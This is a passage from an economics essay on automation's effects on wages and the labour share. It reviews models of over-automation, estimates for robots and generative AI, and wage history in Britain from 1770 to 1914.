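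Several things could stop the labour share from vanishing. People may remain essential to making robots, in which case robots become more expensive as wages rise. Some services, such as live music, may always need a person. But as wages rise, these services become very expensive compared with everything else, and if consumers respond by spending a shrinking part of their income on them, the labour share still goes to zero.

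Consumers might also keep moving on to new goods faster than firms can automate them. Ray and Mookherjee give an example in which people spread their spending equally over a growing number of goods, and firms have automated only the square root of that number. As the number of goods grows from 100 to 10,000, the number automated grows from 10 to 100, so the automated share falls from 10% to 1%. The labour share then survives, even though firms eventually automate every good that exists today.

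This is close to the reinstatement effect, and Ray and Mookherjee are sceptical of how Acemoglu and Restrepo use it. In *The Race between Man and Machine*, new tasks always go to people first, but Ray and Mookherjee object that some could suit robots from the start. When they assume that researchers can improve machines, robots and human productivity with equal ease, the labour share still falls to zero. Nobody can settle the disagreement by theory alone, because it depends on what kinds of work future technology creates. The long-run result also gives no timetable, so a share that eventually approaches zero could still be at 40% in a century.

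### Do firms automate too much?

Firms automate to save money, but Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) argue in *The AI Layoff Trap* that they will automate more than is good even for their own profits. Workers are also customers, so each layoff reduces spending on other firms' products as well as the employer's own.

In a simple example, an industry has ten identical firms. A worker earns $100 a day, and AI can do the same job for $30, so automating the job saves $70. Displaced workers recover 30% of their lost pay through new jobs or benefits, and workers spend half of their income on this industry's products. Each layoff therefore cuts spending on those products by $35 a day. The firm that makes the layoff has a tenth of the market, so it loses only $3.50 a day in revenue, and its rivals lose the rest.

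Each additional job is harder to hand over to AI than the last. The firm keeps automating until integrating AI into the next job costs $66.50, which is the $70 saving minus the $3.50 of revenue the firm itself loses. If the ten firms decided together, they would count the full $35 of lost revenue and stop when integration cost $35. In the model, integration costs rise in proportion to the number of jobs automated, so the firms automate nearly twice as many jobs as would maximise their joint profit. With a very large number of firms, they would automate almost exactly twice as many.

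Even a firm that knows this makes more money by automating up to $66.50, whatever its rivals do, and every member of an agreement to hold back would have a reason to break it. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas propose a tax on each automated job equal to the revenue that rivals lose, which here would be $31.50.

Acemoglu and Restrepo argue that falling wages slow automation because cheaper workers are less worth replacing. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that this effect is weak. If layoffs push the wage from $100 to $80, automating a job saves only $50, and each layoff removes only $28 of spending. The gap between how much firms automate and how much would maximise their joint profit then shrinks by only a fifth. With ten firms, automation would stop completely only when the wage had fallen to about $31, almost the price of the AI, so workers would keep their jobs at less than a third of their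 former pay.

Given the assumptions, the reasoning is correct, but Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas count only wages and profits when they conclude that over-automation destroys value. They leave out what customers save. In the basic model, the industry's output is fixed. When spending falls, prices fall until customers buy the same quantity as before, so customers save the revenue that owners lose. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge a version of this problem when they let AI raise output, noting that their measure understates consumers' gain from lower prices.

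The basic model also assumes that owners spend none of their profits in the industry. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas relax this assumption and find that it makes little difference. If owners spent half of their profits there, firms in the example would stop automating at about $64 instead of $66.50. The payments for AI and for integrating it still don't return to the industry as demand. In the economy as a whole, though, those payments are income for engineers, chip makers and power companies, who spend it in turn.

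Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas reply that looking at one industry makes the problem seem smaller than it is, because laid-off workers cut their spending everywhere. That is true, but lower prices in one industry also leave its customers more to spend elsewhere. For total spending to fall, somebody has to save more without anybody investing more. This can happen in a deep recession, particularly if central banks have little room to cut interest rates, and a very fast wave of layoffs might cause such a recession. Over longer periods, saving usually finances investment. In the models of Simon and of Caselli and Manning, the machines that owners buy with their savings eventually raise the wage.

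The argument also depends on how much of their lost income displaced workers recover. Firms would automate the right amount if workers recovered all of it, and too little if workers moved to better-paid work. Studies have found that displaced workers suffer large and lasting earnings losses, so partial recovery is the more realistic assumption for them.

Economists can test the theory by looking at profits. Cheaper production normally raises profits, at least for a while, but in the layoff trap profits fall as firms lay people off, most of all in industries with many small competitors and very capable AI. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledged in March 2026 that layoffs were not yet large enough for this to show up, and described their result as a vulnerability in the economy rather than a crisis already under way.

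## Estimates of automation's effect on average pay

In theory, automation can raise or lower the average wage, so economists have tried to measure its effect. Some use national statistics on output, capital and the labour share. Others compare the places, industries or firms that adopted robots or AI with those that did not. Autor and Kausik have the most optimistic estimate, that a 1% fall in the American labour share raises the average wage by 2.4%. But that figure depends on the unit they use for capital, and studies that observe automation directly have mostly found small effects on pay, some of them negative.

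### The wage-maximising labour share

Autor and Kausik consider an economy with a fixed amount of capital and fixed hours of work, which could use any of a range of technologies. The more automated the technology, the smaller labour's share of output. The wage is zero if labour's share is zero, however much the economy produces. At a share of 100%, workers receive all the output, but it may be small because machines contribute nothing. The wage is therefore often highest at a share in between.

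According to one theorem, under competition and constant returns to scale, the labour share that maximises the wage depends only on *k*, the amount of capital per hour of work. For a given *k*, each labour share determines output per hour, and so the wage. At the wage-maximising share, a 1% fall in the share raises output per hour by 1%, leaving the wage unchanged. Above that share, a 1% fall raises output per hour by more than 1%, so more automation raises pay.

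The best labour share for an actual economy depends on how much output rises as the share falls. The theorem doesn't supply that figure, so it has to be estimated from data or assumed.

### The estimate for twelve countries

Autor and Kausik quantify the theorem using the CES function and American data from 1954 to 2019, along with data from 1995 onwards for Japan and ten European countries. They also use total factor productivity, which measures how much output an economy gets from given amounts of capital and labour. They find the elasticity of substitution that best fits the data, then calculate how the wage would respond to a lower labour share if *k* and total factor productivity stayed the same.

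For the United States, a 1% fall in the labour share directly lowers average pay by 1% but raises output by about 3.4%, so pay rises by 2.4% overall. The estimated effect on pay is positive in all twelve countries, smallest in Italy and largest in Denmark. Autor and Kausik consider the American figure the most reliable because it is based on 66 years of data, compared with 26 for most of the others.

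The American labour share fell by an average of about 0.1% a year over the period. Multiplying that by 2.4 gives roughly a quarter of a percentage point of wage growth a year, or 15.7% of actual wage growth. In the other countries, the labour share rose by 0.06% a year, which Autor and Kausik estimate reduced wage growth by about 6%.

Wages can fall in some sectors even when the average wage rises. A smaller labour share also makes incomes more unequal, because a minority of people own most of the capital. Mineral-rich countries also typically have low labour shares, and a few people often control both the wealth and the government. Norway avoided this by putting its oil revenue into a public fund.

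Autor and Kausik's reasoning excludes falls in the labour share caused by market power, but they get their 15.7% figure by applying the same multiplier to the whole fall since 1954. That figure would therefore be too high if market power caused part of the fall.

### A check on the unit of capital

The estimate has a more basic problem. Autor and Kausik did not make the check that follows, and it does not seem to appear in any published comment on their working paper.

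Their best-fitting elasticity for the United States is 0.92, which is close to the Cobb-Douglas value of 1. In the Cobb-Douglas case, output per hour is *A* × *k*^(1 − λ), where *A* is total factor productivity and λ is the labour share. The wage is λ times this, so

ln *w* = ln *A* + ln λ + (1 − λ) ln *k*.

If *A* and *k* stay fixed, the wage is highest when the labour share λ equals 1/ln(*k*). A 1% fall in the share changes the wage by λ ln(*k*) − 1 per cent.

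But the value of *k*, and therefore its logarithm, depends on whether capital is measured in cents, dollars or thousands of dollars. Autor and Kausik's American estimate implies an average of roughly $200 of capital per hour of work. The table shows the formula's results for that amount in three units, with a starting labour share of 60%.

| Unit of capital | *k* | Best labour share | Effect on the wage of a 1% fall in the share | Implied price of a machine that replaces a full-time worker |
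|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cents | 20,000 | 10% | up 4.9% | $30 |
| Dollars | 200 | 19% | up 2.2% | $3,000 |
| Thousands of dollars | 0.2 | 100% | down 2.0% | $3 million |

The formula gives nearly the published result when capital is measured in dollars. But if the same capital is measured in thousands of dollars, ln(*k*) is negative, and every fall in the labour share lowers the wage.

Changing the unit of capital should have no real effect, but it does here because *A* is assumed to stay fixed as the labour share falls. Describing the same economy in thousands of dollars instead of dollars requires multiplying *A* by 1,000^(1 − λ), a factor that changes with the labour share. If total factor productivity is constant when capital is measured in dollars, it therefore can't be constant when capital is measured in thousands of dollars. Each choice of unit amounts to a different assumption about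 how productive automation is.

In the task model, automating another 1% of tasks raises output by ln(*w*/*R*) per cent, where *w*/*R* is the worker's cost divided by the machine's. In Autor and Kausik's formula, the same step raises output by ln(*k*) per cent. By setting *k* to 200, they in effect assume that the machine does the task for a two-hundredth of what the worker costs.

The last column of the table converts this into a price. With a labour share of 60% and $200 of capital per hour of work, $300 of capital earns as much in a year as a worker earns in an hour. A full-time worker costs about 2,000 hours' pay a year. A machine that costs 1/200 as much would cost ten hours' pay a year, so its price would be $3,000. Few machines that can do a whole job are that cheap. If the machine's capital were measured in thousands of dollars instead, its price would be $3 million. It would then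 cost five times as much a year as the worker, and no firm would buy it.

Moll and colleagues assumed a saving of 30% per automated task, which corresponds to a machine priced at about $420,000. At that saving, automation that lowers the labour share by 1% lowers the wage by about 0.8% while capital is fixed and raises it by about 0.4% once capital has adjusted, both far from 2.4%.

Autor and Kausik partly recognise that units matter, since they convert other currencies into euros to make the countries comparable. If they had left Japan's capital in yen, the Cobb-Douglas formula would have given Japan an estimated wage gain about three percentage points higher. The American estimate has a standard error of only 0.04, but this includes only uncertainty about the elasticity of substitution, not about the saving per task.

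The 15.7% figure may also count some of automation's gains twice, once in total factor productivity and again in the falling labour share. Statisticians normally calculate growth in total factor productivity as the output growth left over after accounting for growth in capital and labour, so it already includes any gain from automation that lets firms produce more with the same capital and hours. Autor and Kausik's components add up to within about 1% of actual American wage growth, but that doesn't show that they divided the growth correctly among its causes.

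The theorem still holds, and the labour share can fall while wages rise. But economists can't use the estimate to establish that the labour share is too high in these countries, or how much its fall has raised pay. They need evidence about particular kinds of automation for that.

### Industrial robots

Robots are useful to study because there are records of which industries installed them. *Robots and Jobs* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2020) compared 722 American commuting zones (local labour markets) between 1990 and 2007. American firms added about one robot per thousand workers from 1993 to 2007, mostly in a few industries such as car-making. Zones that specialised in those industries were therefore much more exposed to robots than others.

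American firms might have bought robots in response to local problems such as poor labour relations, which could make a simple comparison misleading. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore used robot adoption in the same industries in Europe, which was ahead of the United States, to isolate the part of American adoption that came from better technology.

"Robots and Jobs" found that one more robot per thousand workers reduced hourly wages in a commuting zone by 0.77% relative to a zone with no exposure. It also reduced the share of the population in work by 0.39 percentage points, or about six jobs per robot. Wages and employment had followed similar trends in exposed and unexposed zones between 1970 and 1990, before robots spread, which makes it more likely that robots were the cause. Other information technology and overall investment had no such negative effects. This fits the theory that machines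 that take over workers' tasks affect pay differently from more capital of the kind already in use.

The national estimate comes from a model in which robots also make goods cheaper for people in other places and raise the income of shareholders everywhere. Including these effects reduces the estimated wage loss from 0.77% to 0.42%, and the estimated job loss from about six per robot to 3.3. A wage loss of 0.42% over 14 years is about 0.03% a year, which is much smaller than normal wage growth.

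The national estimate is less certain than the local one because it depends on the model. Acemoglu and Restrepo assume that robots do their tasks about 30% more cheaply than people. Their results imply that the supply of robot services in an area responds only weakly to demand, so much of the gain goes to the companies that make and install robots. If those companies could expand more easily over time, more of the gain would reach workers and customers.

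In *Robots at Work* (2018), Graetz and Michaels compared industries in 17 countries from 1993 to 2007 and found a more favourable result. Robots added about 0.36 percentage points a year to the growth of output per hour and lowered the industries' output prices. They had no significant effect on total employment, although low-skilled workers' share of it fell. According to Acemoglu and Restrepo, Graetz and Michaels also found that robots raised wages.

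An extra 0.36 percentage points of growth a year makes output per hour about 5% higher after 14 years. By the wage identity, the average wage in those industries would have risen unless robots also cut the labour share by about 5% of its initial value. However, part of any rise may only reflect the smaller proportion of low-skilled workers.

### Gains and losses outside the automating industry

Studies of single industries miss what happens to workers in other industries. Autor and Salomons tried to include these effects in *Is Automation Labor Share–Displacing*, using four decades of data on industries in many countries. They measured automation as growth in an industry's total factor productivity that was common across countries, which filters out purely national causes.

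The study found that when an industry became more productive, its own employment fell, because its sales did not grow enough to make up for the labour it saved. But industries that bought its products could produce more cheaply, and rising incomes increased spending throughout the economy. These effects created more jobs than the industry lost. The industry's labour share also fell, and other industries did not offset that fall. Automation in this sense therefore raised employment while lowering labour's share of income.

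These results support the task model's prediction about the labour share, but they don't isolate automation's effect, because total factor productivity grows when firms improve their management or design better products, as well as when machines replace people. They also don't show whether output per hour grew enough to raise hourly pay.

The same spillovers explain why local studies can find losses even when the country as a whole gains. Suppose robots cut pay in car-making towns by 1%, and cheaper cars raise the buying power of wages everywhere by 0.6%. Real wages then fall by 0.4% in the car towns and rise by 0.6% elsewhere. A researcher who compares the two finds a loss of 1%, because both benefit equally from cheaper cars and the comparison cancels that gain out. If a tenth of workers live in car towns, the national average real wage rises by 0.5%.

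Local spending makes the difference larger. When factory workers lose their jobs, they spend less at nearby shops and restaurants, which hurts workers there too. Acemoglu and Restrepo found job losses in the exposed zones in retail, construction and personal services, which use few or no robots. The extra spending from lower prices and higher profits, by contrast, is spread across the country.

Comparisons between places also can't show a wage recovery that happens everywhere. When Acemoglu and Restrepo extended their period to 2014, the estimated wage loss per robot was about 40% larger and the employment loss about 40% smaller. Apparently, wages in the exposed areas had kept falling relative to wages elsewhere, and some of the jobs had come back. These results are consistent with the theory that investment eventually raises the average wage, because such a rise would also occur in areas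 with few robots.

Local results still matter because many people can't easily move. But a local loss of 0.77% doesn't imply a national loss of the same size. To work out the national effect from the local one, economists have to estimate how much workers elsewhere gained, which comparisons between areas can't measure directly.

### Generative AI and pay so far

Generative AI, including chatbots such as ChatGPT, has spread much faster than robots did. Its effect on pay has so far been small, at least in the best data. There is more evidence that it has reduced hiring, particularly of young people.

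The most precise estimates come from Denmark, where researchers can link surveys to official records of everybody's earnings. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) uses a survey of 25,000 workers in 11 occupations highly exposed to chatbots, including accountants, software developers and teachers. It compares workers who used chatbots with similar workers who didn't, before and after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.

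By December 2024, using chatbots had no detectable effect on earnings, hours or hourly wages, even among people who used them daily or reported large gains in productivity. The estimates rule out an average effect larger than 2% in either direction. The only sign of higher pay was among people who moved into a new occupation. Chatbot users did this more often, and the earnings of those who moved grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed workers, but too few people moved to raise the average.

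An effect of 2% would be about a year's normal growth in productivity, so the comparison could still have missed a modest gain or loss. It also has the same limitation as the local robot studies. If chatbots make accountancy cheaper and push down the pay of all accountants equally, comparing users with non-users will show no difference. The data stop at the end of 2024, so they don't cover the effects of later systems.

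More recent Danish data show an effect on jobs but still none on wages. Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler (2026), in *AI Adoption and Firm Size*, followed firms that first used AI in 2023 and compared each firm's employment with its 2021–2022 path. By late 2025, relative to firms that did not use AI, employment at these firms had fallen 11% below that path overall and 25% below it in the occupations most exposed to AI. The firms had hired fewer people but had not laid off more, and wages had not responded.

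Humlum and Vestergaard had found no effect on employment at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use. The results may differ partly because the gap that Bonin and colleagues found took time to develop, growing steadily to about 6% after two years. The gap also came entirely from firms with fewer than 100 full-time-equivalent employees. Bonin and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the decline, because a firm that plans to stay small may adopt AI as part of the same plan. The firms were too small to have much effect on total Danish employment.

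American payroll records show a similar pattern. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used monthly data from the payroll company ADP on between 3.5 and 5 million workers. From November 2022 to June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the others. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the others, up from a gap of 15% a year earlier. There was no comparable gap among experienced workers, and total employment in the sample grew.

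Real base pay grew at about the same rate in more and less exposed occupations. To allow for the changing mix of workers, Brynjolfsson and colleagues also looked separately at people who stayed in the same firm and at new recruits. Real base pay grew somewhat more slowly in exposed jobs among those who stayed, while starting pay for young recruits had no obvious relation to exposure. These differences in pay were small compared with the gap in employment.

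Base pay leaves out bonuses, overtime and company shares, which are an important part of income in many of the most exposed jobs. AI may also not be the main cause of the employment gap. Exposed occupations employ more graduates, and controlling for this roughly halves the estimate. Some of the gap also opened before ChatGPT, and the gap is smaller in national surveys than in the ADP data. Brynjolfsson and colleagues present their figures as early indicators, not as the measured effect of AI.

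*The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a paper from the investment firm Apollo, reaches the opposite conclusion, that AI has reduced pay but not jobs. Edlich and Slok measured the exposure of 321 American occupations to AI from records of how people use the AI model Claude. After 2023, real wages in the most exposed occupations grew 6.7 percentage points less than in the others, with no detectable change in employment. They estimate the loss at $28 billion a year for 5.8 million workers, or about $4,800 each.

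However, only 11 occupations counted as highly exposed, so a few unusual ones could produce the whole result. The economist Ben Zipperer finds the sample too small to be convincing, according to a CNBC report relayed in Chinese by 凤凰网科技's *AI暂时还没抢走你的工作，但已经在冲击你的钱包* (2026). Zipperer adds that if AI makes software cheaper, firms may spend the savings in other parts of the economy and raise pay there. The gap between exposed and other occupations would then overstate the loss to programmers. Technology firms had also hired too many people earlier, and their demand for programmers cooled after the pandemic, which could have held down pay even without AI.

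Aarhus University's *AI and Its Impact on Jobs, Skill Requirements, and Wages* reports that greater exposure to AI has raised Danish wages on average, but that pay fell for employees in knowledge-intensive services, such as accountants and programmers, and rose for less-educated workers. Exposure measures how much of a job AI could affect, whether or not the worker uses it, so this result doesn't directly contradict Humlum and Vestergaard's comparison of users with non-users.

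Autor argues that exposure to automation alone isn't enough to predict the effect on pay, because the effect depends on which part of the job the machine takes over. Over the past 40 years, computers changed the work of both accounting clerks and inventory clerks. Employment of accounting clerks fell by 32% while their pay rose by 39%, whereas employment of inventory clerks grew by 175% and their pay fell by 13%. If a machine takes over the simple part of a job, the remaining workers need more expertise and can earn more. If it takes over the difficult part, more people can do the job, and pay tends to fall.

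Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that these two effects may be cancelling out now. Alternatively, wages may be slow to adjust because employers rarely cut the pay of existing staff and find it easier to stop recruiting, in which case AI could still lower pay later. Acemoglu sees no convincing evidence yet that AI has significantly changed wages in any industry or group, but 凤凰网科技 reports that he expects the eventual effect in the United States to fall more on pay than on jobs. American workers change jobs often and have relatively weak social insurance, so many who lose a job may have to accept a worse-paid one.

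## Britain from 1770 to 1914: stagnant wages, then growth

Britain, the first country to industrialise, has a record of pay that covers several generations. Robots have been spreading for only a few decades and chatbots for a few years, too short a time to show such long-run effects. In *Engels' pause*, the economic historian Robert Allen (2009) found that output per worker grew by almost half between 1780 and 1840 while real wages hardly rose. He named the episode after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English workers in 1845. Wages then more than doubled by 1900. Later research has mostly confirmed that wages grew slowly at first, but it is doubtful whether the labour share fell.

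### Allen's figures

The last row of the table applies the wage identity to each period.

| | 1780–1840 | 1840–1900 |
|---|---|---|
| Output per worker | up 46% | up 90% |
| Real wage | up 12% | up 123% |
| Implied labour share (proportional change) | down 23% | up 17% |

Wages stagnated most between 1800 and 1830, when output per worker grew by 0.63% a year but real wages did not grow.

The implied fall of 23% is larger than in Allen's own series, where the labour share drops from 55% in 1780 to 49% in 1840. The headline figures exaggerate the gap between output and wages. Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, recalculated the growth of output per worker by the same method and got 39%. The 12% figure for wage growth comes from an older price index, and Allen's own index gives 18%. With these two figures, the labour share falls by 15%, from 55% to 47%,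 which is close to the 49% in Allen's series. By about 1900 the labour share had returned to its late eighteenth-century level.

Capital's share of income, meanwhile, rose from about 20% to over 40% by the middle of the century, as the shares of both landowners and workers fell. The profit rate, meaning yearly profits before depreciation as a percentage of the capital stock, rose from about 10% to over 20% and then levelled off.

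### Why wages might have had to wait for capital

Allen explains both periods by the supply of capital. Mechanical spinning, the steam engine and other inventions let workers produce more, but using them required investment in mills and machines, and in houses and streets for the growing towns. Capital was scarce, so its return rose. Ordinary workers saved nothing on average, according to surviving household budgets, so the money for investment had to come from profits and rents. As profits grew, investment rose from about 6% of national income in 1760 to 11% in the 1830s. By mid-century, capital was growing fast enough to match the new technology, and wages began to rise with output.

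This resembles the depot where packers learn to load faster but get no more lorries. In the model, new technology makes each worker more productive rather than having machines take over tasks, and the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is only about 0.2 in 1810. With a capital share of 0.3, and ignoring land, a 1% rise in workers' effectiveness would lower the wage by 0.5% if capital did not grow. Investment kept wages from falling, but for decades it was too slow to raise them.

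A simulation from 1770 to 1913 reproduces the long stagnation and the later growth at about the right dates. Several assumptions drive this result:

- **Population growth.** When Allen removes it, wages keep up with output, because the economy no longer has to equip and house so many new workers. Population grew just as fast after 1860, however, and by then capital was keeping pace.
- **Faster technical progress.** If productivity keeps growing at its pre-industrial rate, incomes don't grow and the shares don't change.
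- **Saving only by owners.** Capitalists save about 20% of their income and landowners about 14%. Saving by workers would have let capital catch up sooner.
- **The low elasticity.** Allen calculated it from estimates of the income shares in 1770 and 1860, in which labour's share falls by ten percentage points.

The last assumption matters most for the labour share. Because the simulation takes the fall in the share between 1770 and 1860 as an input, it can test when the share fell but not whether it fell. If the share was really the same in both years, the same calculation would give a different elasticity.

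Other historians blame bad harvests, the Napoleonic Wars and the Corn Laws, which kept out cheap foreign grain until 1846. Allen thinks these were incidental, since the model fits without them. That is rather weak evidence, because a model calibrated to the whole fall in the labour share would fit even if high food prices had caused part of it.

### How much did real wages rise?

Historians largely agree about money wages but disagree about prices. Feinstein (1998), in *Pessimism Perpetuated*, found that the living standard of the average working-class family improved by less than 15% between the 1780s and the 1850s, after adjusting for unemployment, the number of dependants and the costs of urban life. The main optimist is Gregory Clark, whose series in *The Condition of the Working Class in England, 1209-2004* (2005) starts from builders' wages. Feinstein's, Allen's and Clark's series all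 show roughly stagnant real wages up to 1815. Between 1815 and 1851, real wages rise by 21% in Feinstein's series, 25% in Allen's and 51% in the updated version of Clark's.

Much of the argument is about bread. Clark at first assumed that bread and flour took 18.5% of a working family's budget, based partly on a political pamphlet from 1734, while Feinstein put them at about 30%. Allen checked both figures against the amount of wheat available. The lower figure implied that people ate much less wheat than was available, and the higher one that they ate more, so he chose 28.5%. Clark later raised his estimate to about 30% but kept his own bread prices, which are also disputed. Acemoglu and the economist Simon Johnson reviewed these choices in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (2024) and preferred Allen's index.

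Consumption data provide a check that doesn't depend on a price index. In *Is There Still Life in the Pessimist Case?*, the historian Joel Mokyr inferred living standards from people's consumption of certain key goods. According to Acemoglu and Johnson, he found that living standards grew by less than half a per cent a year between 1815 and 1849, which favours the pessimists.

Estimates of annual pay also depend on how many days people worked. Historians often know only what a labourer earned in a day, and multiply it by an assumed 250 days. Humphries and Weisdorf (2016), in *Unreal Wages?*, instead collected the pay of men hired by the year, including the value of their food and lodging. They found that annual real pay had grown continuously since 1650. Comparing it with day rates, they estimated that labourers in the industrial period worked as many as 325 days a year. They note that day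 wages also diverge from output per person in France, Germany and several other countries, so assumptions about the working year may distort the record there too.

This makes workers' yearly incomes look better, but not necessarily their hourly wages. Someone who works 325 days instead of 250 at the same daily rate earns 30% more a year. The method also assumes that day labourers earned about as much in a year as the minority of men on annual contracts.

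### Did the labour share fall?

Allen's main series divides real wages, adjusted for consumer prices, by real output, adjusted for the prices of what Britain produced. This distorts the labour share if the two sets of prices change at different rates, as they did in this period. Cotton cloth and other manufactured exports became much cheaper, while workers spent most of their money on food and rent. Between 1801 and 1840, the price of British exports relative to imports fell by 44%.

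Crafts redid the calculation with newer estimates of output and its prices. Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker rose by 38%. Workers' pay rose by 21% when adjusted for the prices of what they bought, but by 44% when adjusted for the prices of what they produced. The labour share therefore rose slightly, from 57% to 59%. On these figures, capital's share still grew, from 17% in 1770 to 31% in 1860, but almost entirely at the expense of land, whose share fell from 22% to 8.5%.

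Allen had partly anticipated this objection by using money values throughout, and he found that the labour share fell from 50% in 1801 to 45% in 1841. But that calculation relies on older estimates of national income. His 2019 estimates, based on social tables (lists of classes and their incomes compiled at the time), put the share at 56.6% in both 1798 and 1846.

The table compares the estimates.

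| Estimate | Real pay, 1780–1840 | Labour share |
|---|---|---|
| Feinstein | up 12% | none |
| Allen | up 18% | 55% in 1780, 49% in 1840 |
| Crafts | up 21% | 57% in 1780, 59% in 1840 |
| Humphries and Weisdorf | up 35% | about 70% around 1850 |
| Clark | up 46.5% | 60% in 1780, 64.5% in 1840 |

The evidence now favours a fairly steady labour share, and only Allen's 2009 series shows a large fall. Crafts's figures are rough too, though. They jump from 59% in 1840 to 65% in 1850 and return to 60% in 1860, so they could miss a change of a few points in either direction.

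The newer figures also weaken the case for scarce capital as the cause of the stagnation. They put the profit rate at 10% in 1770, 15% in 1800 and 14% in 1830. Most of the increase therefore came before 1800, whereas in Allen's account it should have come in the following decades.

Crafts explains low wage growth more simply, arguing that there was little productivity growth to share. Output per worker rose by only 25% in the 60 years to 1830. Textiles, metals and machine-making employed 13% of workers even in 1851, and before 1830 steam power added at most 0.02 percentage points a year to productivity growth. Population was also growing at 1.1% a year, about three times as fast as before 1770. If the pattern of earlier centuries had held, this growth would have lowered real wages by about a quarter by 1820. Instead they rose by 12%, which Crafts considers quite a good outcome.

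### The handloom weavers

Average pay can hold steady while pay in one trade collapses. In the cotton industry, machines took over spinning first. Turning 100 pounds of raw cotton into yarn took over 50,000 hours of work in the early eighteenth century and about 300 by 1795. People still wove at home on handlooms, so the cheap yarn made more work for them. A weaver's weekly earnings rose from 75 pence in 1770 to 276 pence in 1805 (£1 was then 240 pence).

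By 1820 weavers' earnings had fallen to 99 pence, and by 1830 they were back at 75, although living costs were much higher than in 1770. A parliamentary committee calculated that a weaver's weekly income bought 281 pounds of basic food around 1800 but only 103 pounds around 1820. Workers in cotton factories earned about 120 pence throughout. The average wage across the industry, one of the most innovative in the country, fell from 200 pence in 1806 to 108 in 1820.

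This barely affected the national average wage. In 1801 about 164,000 of Britain's roughly 4.7 million workers, or 3.5%, were handloom weavers. If they had earned the average wage and lost half of it, the average would have fallen by less than 2%, which wage growth elsewhere could easily offset.

Acemoglu and Johnson blame the fall in handloom weavers' pay on the power loom, a weaving machine that factories began to adopt in the 1810s. But by 1820 Britain had only about 14,000 power looms, against 240,000 handloom weavers, and weavers' pay had already fallen by almost 60% since 1806. Overcrowding probably explains a good part of this early fall. Weaving was easy to learn and needed little money to start, and the number of weavers grew by 30% over the same years. After 1820 the power loom became the main cause of falling pay. By the mid-1820s one boy minding two power looms could make up to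 15 times as much cloth as a handloom weaver, and by 1833 there were 100,000 power looms.

Most weavers stayed in the trade regardless, and their number did not drop much until the 1830s. Cotton factories employed only 11,000 weavers in 1820, many of them women and children, and there were few other jobs in Lancashire. Many weavers also disliked the long hours and discipline of the factory. By 1850 only about 40,000 remained in the trade.

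### What Acemoglu and Johnson conclude

The weavers' decline may have helped persuade the economist David Ricardo that machinery could harm workers. Acemoglu and Johnson argue that automation's effect on workers depends on whether it raises demand for labour in other work. Automation in spinning benefited workers because it created a huge demand for weaving, which people still did by hand. Mechanised weaving did not create similar demand for hand spinning, since spinning was already mechanised. Cheaper cloth did not free much money for other purchases either, because clothing was a small part of most budgets.

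In their account, wages rose after about 1850 because railways, heavy industry and new manufacturing methods created tasks for people, such as design, repair and clerical work. Workers also gained the power to claim part of the proceeds. Before 1832, fewer than one man in ten could vote, and the law stopped workers from bargaining collectively. Later in the century, more men got the vote and trade unions could negotiate over pay.

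Acemoglu and Johnson also argue that none of this was inevitable, because inventors and employers choose which technologies to develop and how to use them. They expect AI to be good for workers if it gives people new tasks and better information for decisions. They think it could be as bad for labour as the early factories, or worse, if firms use it mainly to automate work and monitor staff.

The contrast between spinning and weaving is good evidence that a machine's effect depends on the demand for related work. Explanations for the later recovery are harder to test because new tasks, stronger unions and more plentiful capital all arrived within a few decades, and Allen's model produces the recovery from capital alone, without votes or unions. The timing is also uncertain. Crafts points out that lower-middle-class families grew from 8.6% of all families in 1798 to 15.4% in 1846, which suggests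 that new kinds of work were spreading well before 1850.

### The later nineteenth century

Historians broadly agree that real wages grew steadily from the middle or late 1830s. Allen estimates that they grew by 1.6% a year between 1860 and 1900, while output per worker grew by 1.0%. Under the wage identity, these rates imply that the labour share rose by about a quarter over those 40 years.

The true rise was probably smaller, because the earlier movement in relative prices had now reversed. From the 1870s, railways and steamships brought in cheap American grain, so food became cheaper relative to what British workers produced. Their wages could therefore buy more without taking a larger share of national income. The rise would also be small if the labour share was already 58% in 1856, as one estimate by other historians suggests, because Allen's series peaks at about 60% around 1900. It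 then slips in the decade before the First World War.

Allen accepts that cheap food and the chance to emigrate to North America or Australia helped workers, but he attributes most of the wage growth to technology and investment. Output per worker grew by 90% between 1840 and 1900, which was enough to roughly double real wages because the labour share was either steady or rising.

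## From stable shares to record lows: 1900 to 2026

The statisticians Arthur Bowley and Josiah Stamp found that British workers received about the same fraction of national income in 1924 as in 1911, despite the First World War. In 1937 Bowley claimed that a constant labour share was a general feature of British wage history. Economists later called this Bowley's law and for decades applied it to industrial economies in general. Since about 1980, however, the labour share has fallen in many countries, and in 2026 it reached a record low in the United States. Real pay has mostly kept rising, though more slowly than output.

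### How a constant share became an accepted fact

In 1939 John Maynard Keynes called the stability of labour's share "a bit of a miracle", because British and American statistics both showed it and no theory explained it. Better national accounts seemed to confirm it in the early 1950s. In 1961 the economist Nicholas Kaldor listed it among six "stylised facts", broad regularities that any theory of growth should explain. He meant averages over long periods and accepted that labour's share moves with booms and recessions.

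The wage identity implies that when the labour share is constant, pay grows exactly as fast as output per hour. Economists could therefore treat a forecast of productivity as a forecast of wages. Constant shares also helped make the Cobb-Douglas function popular.

Robert Solow was sceptical as early as 1958 that the labour share was unusually stable. The share rises and falls in individual industries, and many of these movements cancel out in the national total. Solow found that the American total was no steadier than this cancelling would make it, so its stability needed no special explanation.

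The labour share also looks less constant over longer periods. Thomas Piketty and Gabriel Zucman's *Capital Is Back* (2014) reconstructs British and French accounts over about two centuries, deducting depreciation and counting land and housing as capital. In these data, capital received 35–40% of national income in the nineteenth century, 20–25% in the mid-twentieth and 25–30% by the early twenty-first. The labour share therefore rose by about 15 points, was near its peak when Kaldor was writing, and then lost roughly a third of that gain.

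### The decline since about 1980

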